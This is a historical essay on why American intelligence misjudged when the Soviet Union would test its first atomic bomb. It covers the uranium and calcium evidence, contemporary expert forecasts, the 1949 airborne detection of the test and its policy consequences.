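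Analysts then assumed in their forecasts that these measures would succeed. In a March 1948 report, they assumed that the controls were working and concluded that Soviet atomic plants were running near capacity for lack of equipment. This meant estimating the effect of their own government's policy, for which they also had little evidence. Lowenhaupt, who had helped to apply the controls, later called their effect on the Soviet program "problematical". He was sure only that they had forced Soviet and East European factories to make more kinds of equipment for themselves.

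The ceiling was weak because it relied on a survey from the 1930s and counted only the deposits that Western geologists knew about. It did not account for ore that new prospecting might find. By 1946, according to Steury, the Soviets were mining usable ore in the Urals, and Western intelligence had no direct evidence that it existed. The analysts did know that the Soviets were looking for uranium. A German scientist had told them that a former director of the Joachimsthal uranium mines in Czechoslovakia was prospecting near Tashkent.

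Forecasts of uranium supply remained confident. The July 1949 estimate put Soviet production at 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, most of it from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. It predicted that the Soviets would exhaust the Saxon deposits in about a year, but miners were still working there in 1990.

A country with only poor ore can still obtain uranium, but it needs far more labor and money. One ton of uranium requires at least two tons of ore that is half uranium, or a hundred tons of ore that is one percent uranium. A government that used prisoners to build its nuclear sites might accept that. The uranium estimate therefore included a guess about how much Stalin was willing to spend, although it appeared to be about geology.

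A shortage of uranium should also have affected the number of Soviet bombs more than the date of the first. The June 1947 report estimated that the Soviets already had 514 tons of oxide, enough for perhaps 300 tons of metal. According to the figures the analysts were using two years later, one large reactor of the American type needed about 100 tons to start, and each ton would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms. The reactor's first load alone would therefore have produced more than enough plutonium for a bomb.

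The memorandum to Truman is consistent with this. Geologists had by then persuaded the CIA that Soviet uranium reserves were larger than it had thought, so its analysts raised their estimate of the 1955 bomb stockpile to at most 20 if the Soviets finished their first bomb in 1953, or at most 50 if they finished it in 1950. The analysts did not suggest that the extra uranium made the earlier date more likely. Six months later, the CIA reported that it still could not reappraise its earlier estimates.

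In a July 1948 paper, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee forecast a Soviet bomb by January 1951. That was about 16 months too late, but closer than the American estimate of mid-1953. The committee had also relied mainly on the shortage of uranium. Arneson noted in 1949 that the two countries worked out the figures for Soviet mining and ore stocks together. Neither had independently checked the other's work, so their agreement about uranium was weak confirmation.

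Uranium could still have delayed the first bomb if the Soviets had been unable to refine it into metal quickly enough. Western intelligence had unusually good evidence on that question from a chemical plant in Germany.

### Calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported in Berlin that the former I. G. Farben plant in Bitterfeld, an industrial town in the Soviet zone, had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. He believed the calcium had some use in atomic explosives, but was wrong about what it was. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues recognized the actual use at once. During the war, German scientists had used calcium to remove the oxygen from uranium oxide and produce uranium metal. Nikolaus Riehl, who had led that work, was now in the Soviet Union.

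By mid-January 1947 other sources had confirmed the story and added details. The Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, distilled to remove impurities.

Steury compares this with American production of three to five tons a year and calls the quantity phenomenal. The comparison is a little misleading because Lowenhaupt gives the American figure as production for non-atomic purposes, and the United States normally made its reactor uranium with magnesium, which was cheaper. During the war, Bitterfeld itself had made about five tons of calcium a month for radio tubes, and 20 tons of calcium alloys, mainly for railway bearings. Lowenhaupt also says the Soviets required the 30 tons, whereas Steury says the plant was already shipping that much.

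The calcium's purity was harder to explain away. Elements such as boron absorb neutrons, and even a tiny amount can stop a chain reaction, so anyone making uranium for a reactor needs extremely pure calcium. The British and Americans surveyed other uses of the metal and found no German industry that had ever needed distilled calcium on such a scale.

In theory, 30 tons of calcium a month can produce almost 90 tons of uranium metal. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* gives a practical figure of 60 tons, or about 720 tons a year if the plant kept up that rate. That was close to the 700 tons that two large American plutonium reactors would need in their first year, 200 to load them and 500 to keep them running.

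In 1947, an agent with access to the plant's records supplied papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. Other reports had placed Riehl's group in Elektrostal and described shipments of uranium ore there. An American metallurgist analyzed samples of the calcium and found them pure enough for reactor work. The British had their own agent in the plant, who sent monthly shipping figures box by box. By 1948, Lowenhaupt writes, the British and Americans knew as much about the technical side of the calcium operation as the Soviets did.

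The June 1947 report inferred from the calcium that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts. But it objected that the estimated ore reserves could not support a project of that size. At 60 tons a month, the Soviets would have used up their estimated uranium supply in less than four years. The report concluded that the program was not going well.

Analysts could also have concluded from the size of the calcium order that the Soviets had enough uranium to use it on. Soviet planners presumably knew how much uranium they had, and probably would not have ordered so much calcium otherwise. Lowenhaupt recalls that nobody considered this.

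The evidence from calcium and from uranium ore still conflicted in 1949. The stock of distilled calcium was enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the analysts calculated from the ore that the Soviets probably had 850 tons and could have no more than 1,320. They used the lower figures to limit their estimate of the program's size, and assumed one large reactor instead of the two suggested by the calcium.

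The analysts were also unsure what kind of reactor it was. Neutrons from splitting atoms move too fast to sustain a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, so a reactor needs very pure graphite or heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) to slow them. In July 1949 the analysts had proof of a large Soviet effort to produce heavy water, but not even a low-grade rumor about graphite. Arneson explained that if the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The analysts kept mid-1950 as the earliest date in their estimate because the Soviets appeared to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium and nobody could rule out graphite.

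A graphite reactor in the southern Urals made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Kurchatov told Stalin in 1946 that he had chosen graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

The calcium also pointed to graphite. Soviet specifications allowed less than one part per million of boron, and a heavy-water reactor can tolerate more impurities than that. Lowenhaupt suspects that the analysts missed the clue because the Americans, once they had learned to make very pure uranium, used it in both kinds of reactor and assumed the Soviets might do the same. This small case of mirror-imaging led the analysts to overlook useful evidence of how far the Soviets had got.

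### Explaining the error

Lowenhaupt himself calls the treatment of the calcium evidence "hubris". The analysts trusted their knowledge of Soviet geology over the apparent judgment of the Soviets themselves. In their defense, orders for calcium showed what Soviet officials planned, and plans often fail, especially in a war-damaged country attempting something new. That was a reason to doubt the calcium evidence, but the analysts should have doubted their ore estimate at least as much.

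Willard Machle came to a similar view within a week of Truman's announcement. He headed the Office of Scientific Intelligence, which had issued the estimate of 24 August. He complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant that estimates of Soviet uranium had rested entirely on geological reasoning.

Another explanation, from Steury, is that most of the analysts were scientists used to hard data and may not have known what to do with reports from secret agents. Lowenhaupt's memoir makes this hard to accept. He describes the first report from Bitterfeld as the lead his section had been waiting for, and he flew to Ohio to question one of the plant's metallurgists himself. In 1948 British and American officials trusted the calcium evidence enough to plan sabotage. They wanted an agent to contaminate the calcium with a special form of boron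 that would ruin Soviet reactor fuel, but distillation at Bitterfeld stopped for a year and the agent lost his nerve.

The calcium evidence was also hard data, consisting of tonnages, shipping papers and chemical analyses, while much of the other reporting was soft. The CIA's *Atomic Research in the USSR* (1948), for example, included an informant's rumor that the physicist Joffe was doing important atomic work in Leningrad. Yet the analysts could accept soft evidence when it agreed with them. The memorandum to Truman included a report that the "highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The report may have been true, but Stalin's impatience was as likely to speed up the program as to be a sign that it was failing.

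Inattention outside the small circle of nuclear specialists probably mattered too. ORE produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 and devoted none of them to the Soviet bomb. Its staff were busy with the Berlin blockade and the possibility of a communist victory in the Italian elections. The nuclear specialists were thinking about little else but the bomb, but they lacked an outside reader with the time and authority to ask why two of their measurements of Soviet uranium disagreed.

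A low opinion of Soviet science may have made the late dates easier to believe. Analysts had to judge Soviet physicists by their prewar research, which was better than many Americans supposed. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, went back to Soviet papers from 1939 and 1940 and found that Soviet nuclear physics had been as advanced as any other country's. They also found that Leningrad had the first cyclotron, a particle accelerator, on the European continent.

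Well over a hundred German technicians worked in the Soviet atomic program under a handful of good scientists, and Western intelligence followed many of them by intercepting their letters home. Lowenhaupt puts the Germans just short of a working reactor, and they had no bomb design to pass on. Steury therefore overstates their progress when he argues that their involvement should have warned the analysts because the physicist Werner Heisenberg had been "on the verge of building a bomb" when the Americans captured him. Riehl's group made an important contribution by producing uranium metal, for which he received a Stalin Prize. Many of the others worked on separating uranium-235, which the plutonium bomb of 1949 did not need.

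Spies gave the Soviets more valuable help, including details of the bomb's design from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on it at Los Alamos. The first Soviet device was a close copy of the Nagasaki weapon. In 1992 the Russian intelligence service released a set of its wartime documents on this espionage. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic Espionage During World War II* (1998) calls their level of detail extraordinary.

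Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. By that estimate, they would otherwise have tested a bomb between the summers of 1950 and 1951. The official earliest date of mid-1950 would then have looked sound, but the most likely date, mid-1953, would still have been two to three years too late. Espionage therefore accounts for a quarter to a half of the error in the most likely date.

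Ignorance of the spies does not fully excuse the analysts either. Steury reports that they considered what the Soviets might have gained from espionage and from German scientists, but decided that the lack of good uranium ore cancelled out those gains. In July 1950, five months after the British arrested Fuchs, the CIA still maintained in its half-yearly estimate that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviets.

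## What experts meant by "having the bomb"

Physicists, generals, senators and reporters also forecast when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Their answers ran from two years to never. They disagreed about Soviet abilities, and they were not all predicting the same event.

### The forecasts

The historian Michael Gordin collected many of the forecasts in the table below in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, adds several from scientists, and Correll (2015) gives those of the armed services. A forecast is "early" if the date it predicted fell before the test of 29 August 1949 and "late" if it fell after.

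| Forecaster | When | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Franck and other project scientists | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years | 2 to 14 months early |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | 28 September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 3 to 6 years late |
| Groves | 9 October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1 to 16 years late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | 18 October 1945 | 6 years | 2 years late |
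| Irving Langmuir, chemist | Late 1945 | 2½ or 3 years (accounts differ) | About a year early |
| Groves | 29 November 1945 | 15 to 20 years | 11 to 16 years late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | 10 December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 20 months early |
| Harrison Brown, chemist | Early 1946 | 3 years | About 6 months early |
| Vandenberg | 18 April 1946 | Probably no more than 5 years | Correct as a limit |
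| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | About 2 years late |
| Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of Los Alamos | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" | No date; the test came 16 months later |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | At least 4 years | At least 2 years 8 months late |
| William Laurence, reporter | November 1948 | About 4 years | About 3 years late |
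| Air Force | Not known | By 1952 | Correct as a limit |
| Army | Not known | 1960 | About 11 years late |
| Navy | Not known | 1965 | About 16 years late |

Groves gave three different ranges in about two months, but he attached different conditions to them. In September he estimated that the Soviets would need three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if they made a major effort, or seven to ten years at a peacetime pace. It is unclear whether he meant the three years to be added to the other figures. In October he said the time needed depended on how hard a country tried and how little it cared about secrecy.

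In November he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a country working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, probably 20. With a great deal of help from the United States, England and Switzerland, it would need five to seven. The October range of five to 20 years covers both cases, so he may not have changed his mind much. But neither case fitted the Soviet Union, which worked in secret and also got help from spies.

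The committee's chairman, Senator McMahon, asked whether these figures were a pure guess. Groves answered that they were his guess, based on what the job had taken the Americans. He added that they might be too low, and that the true figure could be 40 to 50 years.

### Until what?

Gordin calls the vagueness of such forecasts the problem of specification. A date for "the bomb" could refer to any of several events, and the Soviets reached them years apart:

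| Event | Soviet date |
|---|---|
| Understanding the basic design | 1945, with help from spies |
| First working reactor | December 1946 |
| First large plutonium reactor | June 1948 |
| First test | August 1949 |
| A stockpile | After 1949, since the test used up the only bomb |
| A missile able to reach the United States | First long-range flight in August 1957 |

A forecast in August 1945 that the Soviet Union would "have the bomb" in five years would have been nearly four years too late for the first reactor, one year too late for the test and seven years too early for the missile. ORE's estimate of October 1946 did distinguish between the first bomb and a stockpile.

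Groves was roughly right about when the Soviets could catch up on the fundamental science, but his date for their bomb was more than a decade too late. He told the senators that other countries could catch up on the science in about two years. When McMahon objected that the government had already published it, Groves replied that by that definition it had been known since 1939, and that he meant the point at which a country could begin developing its plants. That put the date at November 1947. The Soviets had a small reactor running 11 months before then and a large one seven months after, so Groves was, if anything, a little pessimistic about their science.

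He also described his longer forecast as the time needed to catch up "to where we stand today". In 1945 the United States was making bomb material in several ways, and the Soviets needed only one of them for a test. This might excuse only a small part of his error, because he also spoke plainly of producing a bomb. In June 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviets could not build one within a decade even if they had received the complete American blueprints at the end of the war.

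Groves had taken advice from the companies that built the American plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes a meeting on 1 June 1945 at which industrialists told the Interim Committee, a group planning postwar atomic policy, how long the Soviets would need to copy their work:

- Walter Carpenter of DuPont said at least four or five years for a plutonium plant, assuming that the Soviets already had the basic plans.
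- George Bucher of Westinghouse said at least three years for a full plant that separated uranium with magnets, if German scientists helped.
- James Rafferty of Union Carbide said at least ten years for a plant that separated uranium as a gas, unless the Soviets obtained American knowledge.

The meeting confirmed the committee's view that the United States was three to ten years ahead in production facilities, according to an official history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office. But the plutonium bomb of 1949 needed only the kind of plant Carpenter had described, and the Soviets had their large reactor running three years after he spoke. Rafferty's ten-year estimate had no bearing on the date of the first test. Houghton reports that Groves nevertheless grew more confident in his own long forecast as he listened.

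Soviet statements were just as ambiguous. In November 1947 Foreign Minister Molotov said the secret of the atomic bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". This was true of the design, but the Soviets had no bomb. After Truman announced the 1949 test, the Soviet government said Molotov had meant that they already had the weapon in 1947. *Grave Doubts Held* (1949), a report in the *Otago Daily Times*, distinguished having the secret from having the bomb. Vandenberg's second forecast was also about how long the "secret" would last, so it is hard to say exactly what he got right.

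Gordin argues that this vagueness made forecasters seem to agree more than they did. When several clever people all said "five years", listeners felt reassured, even though the forecasters might have meant different events and had contradictory reasons for the number.

### From when?

Gordin also found that "five years" remained the usual estimate as time passed. In 1946 it meant 1951, so by 1948 the estimate should have fallen to three years. But in September 1948 the CIA gave mid-1953 as the probable date, still about five years away.

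The table supports this only in part. Compton and Laurence, writing in 1948, expected a bomb no earlier than 1952, later than most of the scientists had forecast in 1945 and 1946. But no individual in the table repeated "five years" at a later date, and the CIA kept to mid-1953 until the Soviet test, when that date was less than four years away rather than five. The drift appears between different forecasters, and it is harder to show that any of them kept postponing the date.

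The Americans had so few sources in the Soviet Union that they could infer little if a year went by without any sign of a bomb program. With better sources, they could reasonably have postponed their forecast after such a year, because the program might well have been further behind than it had seemed.

Experts also did not know when the Soviets had begun. Gordin said in a 2010 talk that the Soviets started work on a bomb three times, in 1940, in 1943 and in earnest in 1945. According to Houghton, the *New York Times* suggested after the test that they had been working since January 1939 and so had taken ten years instead of four. With that longer timeline, readers could accept that the Soviets had the bomb without thinking more highly of Soviet science.

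### Secrets and interests

People with more access to secret information tended to give later dates, and Gordin notes that the less informed forecasters came closer. Groves, who knew more about the American project than anyone, was furthest off among the individuals who gave dates. Vandenberg, who knew far less, first estimated two years.

Most of what Groves knew was about American difficulties. He told the senators that DuPont had used over 10,000 subcontractors for its plutonium plant, and that probably half of them had needed special know-how. He also knew that the United States and Britain controlled most of the world's known uranium, but this was too secret to mention. Gordin points out that such secrecy stopped forecasters from correcting one another, because they could not share their evidence. Groves also knew more than the other forecasters about Soviet spying, but seems not to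 have allowed for it.

But the pattern depends heavily on Groves. Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, and Franck and Szilard had worked in the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton, who had directed that laboratory, gave the same four-year estimate as Laurence, a journalist. In September 1945, 300 scientists at Los Alamos signed a memorandum saying that another country would very probably have a bomb "within a few years". All of these scientists had access to secrets, though not to as many as Groves.

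Groves offered the senators a better explanation when he said that forecasts depended on how closely people had dealt with the industrial problems. Engineers who had built the plants remembered the obstacles. The Los Alamos scientists argued that the American experience was a poor guide, because other countries now knew that a bomb would work and could skip much of the research. Many of the physicists had also met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought highly of them, while Groves had heard from a DuPont official that Soviet workers let machinery "pound itself to death".

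Gordin thinks the physicists were partly lucky. Shortages of uranium and equipment slowed the Soviets, as Groves expected, but Stalin could force a poor country to make the sacrifices needed to overcome them. Physics was the one part of the work that terror could not speed up, so a forecast based mainly on the physics was about right. This explanation is a little unfair to Bethe and Seitz, who also considered each country's motives, industry and uranium.

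In the Texas National Security Review roundtable, two reviewers blame the government's errors on its exclusion of outside scientists after the war. Oppenheimer's forecast counts against this explanation, because he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main scientific advisory committee and still thought in 1948 that the Soviets were a long way from a bomb. He called this "a bad guess" at his 1954 security hearing.

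The armed services' forecasts matched their interests. The Air Force would carry atomic bombs, so an early Soviet bomb would make the Air Force more important. Gordin suggests that the Navy may have feared becoming obsolete and preferred a later date. *The only completely safe course* (Fay, 2014) also finds that rivalry between agencies affected the intelligence estimates.

Three numbers are weak evidence of motive, though. Correll does not say when the services made their forecasts, or whether they meant the earliest date or the most likely one. The New Zealand Press Association's *Soviet Atomic Explosion Will Influence Defence Plans In United States* reports that General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in October 1949 that the test had come several months before the Joint Chiefs' earliest estimate. That is hard to reconcile with 1960 and 1965 unless those were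 most likely dates or old forecasts.

Many scientists also had an interest in predicting a short American monopoly, because it strengthened their case for international control of atomic energy. Houghton writes that campaigning for international control alienated them from the people in power, who listened to others instead. Officials had some reason to be suspicious, but a forecast can serve the forecaster's interests and still be accurate. The Air Force's forecast, for example, was the best of the three services'.

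### Had the experts been right?

Gordin holds that nearly everyone, including the physicists, overestimated how long the Soviets would take to build a bomb. But Herbert York, a Manhattan Project physicist, writes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that at the end of the war most atomic scientists expected the Soviets to need four or five years. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. By his account, the test surprised officials and members of Congress because many had forgotten these estimates or had never known them, and because they thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward.

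York and Gordin describe different groups of forecasters. York meant atomic scientists in 1945, and he gave a single range for all of them. Gordin also covers generals, politicians and journalists, and includes forecasts made as late as 1948.

The forecasts in the table support York's account of the scientists of 1945 and 1946. Franck's group, Langmuir and Brown gave dates that were slightly too early, while Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were about two years late. Brown's forecast of early 1949 was in the middle, about six months before the test. Few of them gave York's exact figure, but as a group they did not overestimate how long the Soviets would need. Gordin's description fits Groves, the Army, the Navy and the forecasters of 1948 much better than it fits these scientists.

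The table is not a fair sample, because historians tend to quote striking forecasts. People's memories of having been right also deserve some suspicion. In October 1949 the Federation of American Scientists' *USSR and the Bomb* admitted that nearly everyone, including the federation, had at first seen the Soviet test as confirming what they already thought. The chemist Harold Urey told Time that scientists had never been so sorry to be "so right". But Franck, Brown and the 300 at Los Alamos had put their forecasts in writing years before the test.

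Forgetfulness does not fully explain why officials were surprised, because at least some of them had heard the scientists' forecasts and decided that they were too alarming. In November 1947 Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*, reported that the government had reassessed Soviet prospects and now felt much less urgency. He complained that in 1945 atomic scientists had been "talking glibly" of ten thousand atomic bombs and had repeatedly told the public that the Soviets would catch up within a few years. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, wrote in a 1949 book that opinion had shifted toward a longer wait since the end of the war. Houghton quotes both men.

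## Detecting the 1949 test, and what the surprise changed

American analysts failed to foresee the first Soviet atomic bomb, but an Air Force plane picked up traces of it five days after it exploded. Forecasting the bomb meant judging what Soviet mines and factories would produce, while detecting the test only meant recognizing an explosion that had already happened. Detection could still have failed, because the Soviets announced nothing and the American detection system had been running routinely only since the spring.

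### Building the system

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a former banker who had recently joined the Atomic Energy Commission, asked what the armed forces were doing to detect foreign atomic tests. They were doing nothing. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Navy Secretary James Forrestal did not at first believe this. That June Hillenkoetter estimated that a workable system would take two years. The commission's chairman replied that this was far too long, but the estimate proved about right.

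General Eisenhower, then Army Chief of Staff, gave the job of detecting atomic tests to the Air Force in September 1947. Northrup and Rock, who both wrote from inside the program, point out that his order came with no money or priority.

An atomic explosion shakes the ground, makes a sound wave and throws out radioactive debris, and officials considered using all three to detect a Soviet test. In December 1947 a panel under Oppenheimer expressed "grave doubts" that any suitable technique existed. Oppenheimer thought a bomb exploded high in the air would leave particles too small and scattered to catch. Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small Boston company, disagreed. In March 1948 he calculated that the vaporized bomb would condense into larger particles. American tests in the Pacific that spring proved him right. Filters caught debris thousands of miles away, while the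 seismic and acoustic instruments did poorly.

The Navy had a cheaper idea, which was to look for radioactive material in rain. In *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford recall that a radiation detector on the roof of their laboratory in Washington gave higher readings when it rained. They learned to concentrate the radioactive material with aluminum sulphate, which the city used at its reservoir to make dirt clump and sink. In July 1948 a colleague sampled water in Alaska and found no fission products, so they concluded that the Soviets had not exploded a bomb in the air during the previous several years. By April 1949 the Navy was collecting rain from clean aluminum roofs in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska.

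The Air Force wanted $30 million for research in its first year. The Defense Department's Research and Development Board cut this to $12 million and then to $6 million, and the board's atomic energy committee, first under Oppenheimer, argued that the money could do more good elsewhere. The CIA's forecasts probably made these cuts easier to defend, since a government that expected no Soviet bomb before 1950 or 1951 had less reason to pay for a detector in 1948.

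In *Security and Intelligence*, a paper from the congressional atomic energy committee, Borden (1951) says a handful of individuals may have made the difference between detecting the first two Soviet tests and missing them. He adds that most of them sat on the committee, a claim that flattered its members. But Strauss's role and the fights over money support his general point.

### Alert 112

On 3 September 1949 a WB-29, a bomber converted for weather reconnaissance, flew from Misawa in Japan to Eielson in Alaska. One of its filter papers, exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet, gave 85 counts a minute on a Geiger counter. That exceeded the Air Force's alarm level only because it had been lowered from 100 counts to 50 a month earlier. A second paper from the same plane gave 153 counts, which exceeded even the old level.

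It was the system's 112th alert. The first 111 had natural causes, such as volcanoes and earthquakes. Over the Labor Day weekend, technicians in Alaska and Washington measured how the radioactivity decayed and grew increasingly sure that the filters held fresh fission products. By 16 September, Air Force crews had flown 92 special missions, from Guam to the North Pole and from California to the British Isles. Nobody had told the crews what they were looking for, but they brought back more than 500 radioactive samples.

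Hillenkoetter gave Truman a report on 9 September. In the CIA's *Report of Surveillance* (1949), his staff listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause, but also suggested volcanoes and gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford. With Truman's permission, the Air Force warned the British that the debris would pass north of Scotland. Burr notes that the next routine British sampling flight was not due until 14 September and might have come too late. The British sent up special flights and found more traces. The Navy's chemists found fission products in the rain at Kodiak and in Washington.

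### What the debris revealed

When a nucleus of uranium or plutonium splits, it leaves lighter nuclei, most of them radioactive. Each kind decays at its own fixed rate, so a chemist can work out when the nuclei formed by measuring their proportions. Different kinds give the same date if they formed in an explosion, which creates them all in an instant, but different dates if they built up over months in a reactor. Tracerlab's chemists separated barium, cerium, molybdenum and other elements from the filters and found that the dates agreed, as expected from an explosion.

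The debris also contained evidence of the bomb's design. The chemists found plutonium and neptunium-239, which forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. They inferred a plutonium core inside a uranium shell, as in the Nagasaki bomb. Analysts used the quantity of debris and the weather to estimate a yield of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

A review panel under Vannevar Bush could place the 1949 explosion only between the 35th and 170th meridians east, a band that covers most of the Soviet Union. Acoustic records seemed at first to show nothing, but analysts later found weak signals in the records from two stations and used them to trace the test to Semipalatinsk.

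The laboratories also dated the test with varying precision. Los Alamos put the age of the debris at a month or less, and the Navy thought the explosion had probably happened no earlier than 24 August. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force Chief of Staff, told the Secretary of Defense on 22 September that it had happened between 26 and 29 August. Invention & Technology credits Tracerlab with a date and time only an hour off. Luck must have contributed to that accuracy, and Vandenberg evidently did not rely on Tracerlab's estimate.

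A senior Los Alamos scientist recalled that by 14 September, 95 percent of the experts studying the data believed a bomb had exploded. Bush's panel, which included Oppenheimer, agreed. During this work, the Research and Development Board approved an order to stop spending on detection research. Northrup and Rock report that the board's chairman had to be talked into reversing it.

### The paper of 20 September

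On 20 September, the date on the Bush panel's letter to Vandenberg, the CIA's ORE issued a paper on Soviet atomic warfare that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. By then, the agency's director had known about the radioactive air for at least 11 days.

By then, ORE had lost its scientific branch, and Burr blames the office's detachment from scientific intelligence. ORE also rarely checked such papers with other agencies, as Kuhns (2022) explains in a history of the office, so an Air Force reader had no regular chance to object.

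Secrecy is the other likely reason. The Air Force shared its detection work only with people who had a high clearance and a specific need to know. The Navy scientists complained that they sent the Air Force all their technical results and got little back. When two of them wrote a report on rainwater, officials classified it so highly that for a time they could not read their own work. ORE's writers may not have had access to the September evidence, or they may have known of it but been unable to mention it to readers who did not know.

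Some officials outside the CIA knew more. According to a State Department memorandum, George Kennan, the department's head of policy planning, called four colleagues to his office at 5:30 p.m. on 19 September and told them that the Soviets had exploded an atomic device and that the president would soon announce it. The group was drafting answers to likely questions the day before ORE issued its paper.

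Similar barriers kept evidence of espionage from the nuclear analysts. The document list in the CIA's *Venona Part I Documents Illustrating US Response to Soviet Espionage* includes a CIA official's memorandum on the "failure" of the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee to receive useful counterespionage information. It was written in February 1950, the month the British arrested Fuchs. Such barriers protect secrets and are sometimes necessary, but in September 1949 they left one part of the government forecasting a Soviet test that another part was already analyzing.

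### "An error of a few months"

Hillenkoetter testified before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on 17 October. In his defense, he measured the error only from the estimate's earliest date, mid-1950. Even that ten-month error is worse than it sounds, because a planner who trusted the date would have ruled out a test in 1949. The December 1947 estimate was further off, since it described it as "almost certain" that the Soviets could not produce a bomb before 1951. Hillenkoetter could fairly have said that the analysts had warned readers how little they knew, and that the detection system had worked.

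Several members were unimpressed. Senator Eugene Milliken called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate" and doubted that the country had an adequate intelligence organization or would get one. Representative Chet Holifield defended Hillenkoetter, saying that nobody could order intelligence from Russia like groceries. Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets had stumbled on the best method without help. Hillenkoetter replied, correctly, that Soviet science was very good, but Fuchs's arrest a few months later showed that the Soviets had also had help from espionage.

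CIA analysts issued a new version of the September paper eight days after the hearing. *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) acknowledged the explosion and compared it with the July estimate's earliest date, mid-1950, but left out the later date, mid-1953.

### The announcement and Stalin's silence

Truman announced on 23 September that there was evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks". According to *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Burr, 2019), the White House wanted to announce the test before Moscow could boast about it. Some officials asked that morning for a few more days of chemical analysis, but a telephone call interrupted their meeting with news that a rumor of the test was about to become public. Since Kennan had expected an announcement four days earlier, the rumor probably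 determined only the hour of Truman's statement.

In the statement, which the Truman Library (1949) reproduces, Truman said that other nations had always been expected to develop atomic energy and that the government had taken this into account. The government had expected a Soviet bomb eventually, but not in 1949.

Stalin had no plans to announce the test. He and his colleagues wanted to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own program. Silence also made military sense, because they had no deterrent until they built a second bomb. They did not know that the Americans could detect a test from a distance, and Burr thinks Truman's statement probably stunned them.

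The Soviet government's reply mentioned blasting for construction work and did not admit to a test. It also claimed that the Soviets had possessed the bomb since 1947. A reader who believed this would have supposed that they had been building up a stockpile for two years.

Without the evidence from the air filters and rainwater, Americans might have gone on planning for a first Soviet bomb in 1953 until someone defected or the Soviets tested again, which they did in September 1951.

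### What followed

The CIA first judged, in its weekly summary, that the test would bring no immediate change in Soviet policy. Officials then disagreed for months about the longer term. A CIA estimate of April 1950 recorded wide differences among the agencies over how the bomb affected the chance of war. Burr argues that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South, though the communist victory in China in 1949 could have had the same effect.

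Air Force intelligence soon erred in the opposite direction. Early in October its analysts estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States and return home. The Americans had learned a good deal about the tested bomb from its debris, but very little about how many would follow. The Soviets had only a handful of usable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953.

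The test was one of several reasons for NSC 68, a report of April 1950 in which American officials called for a huge increase in military spending. Truman did not adopt its conclusions until September, after the Korean War had begun. The war did much more than the test to secure the money, though the test may have persuaded officials to ask for it.

The surprise's effect on the hydrogen bomb decision is harder to judge. The physicist Edward Teller had advocated such a bomb for years, and American scientists were already studying the idea. After the Soviet test, the question reached the president within months. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, met at the end of October and advised against an all-out effort. In January 1950 Truman, who was also reacting to events in China, overruled them and ordered the commission to "continue" its work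 on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

A Soviet atomic test in 1951 or 1953 would probably have started the same argument, so Joe-1 is better described as hastening the decision than as causing it. The effect of the surprise itself is less clear. Officials who thought they had years had to decide in about four months. But if the CIA had correctly forecast a 1949 bomb, officials might have begun the debate in 1947 or 1948, so the surprise may have delayed the hydrogen bomb as well as rushed the final decision.

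Intelligence reform had also begun before the test. The CIA already had its Office of Scientific Intelligence. In January 1949, three intelligence veterans reviewing the agency for the National Security Council criticized the poor coordination of scientific intelligence and recommended replacing ORE with a small group of specialists. Hillenkoetter made little progress with such proposals. His successor, Smith, began by carrying out most of the council's 1949 recommendations, according to the CIA's *The Smith Years* (1994).

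Steury nevertheless finds that critics cited the missed Soviet bomb more often than any other specific failure when explaining why ORE had to be closed. ORE stayed open for more than a year after that failure and closed only after also failing to predict the invasion of South Korea.

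## An unclear threshold: the Soviet hydrogen bomb, 1953 to 1955

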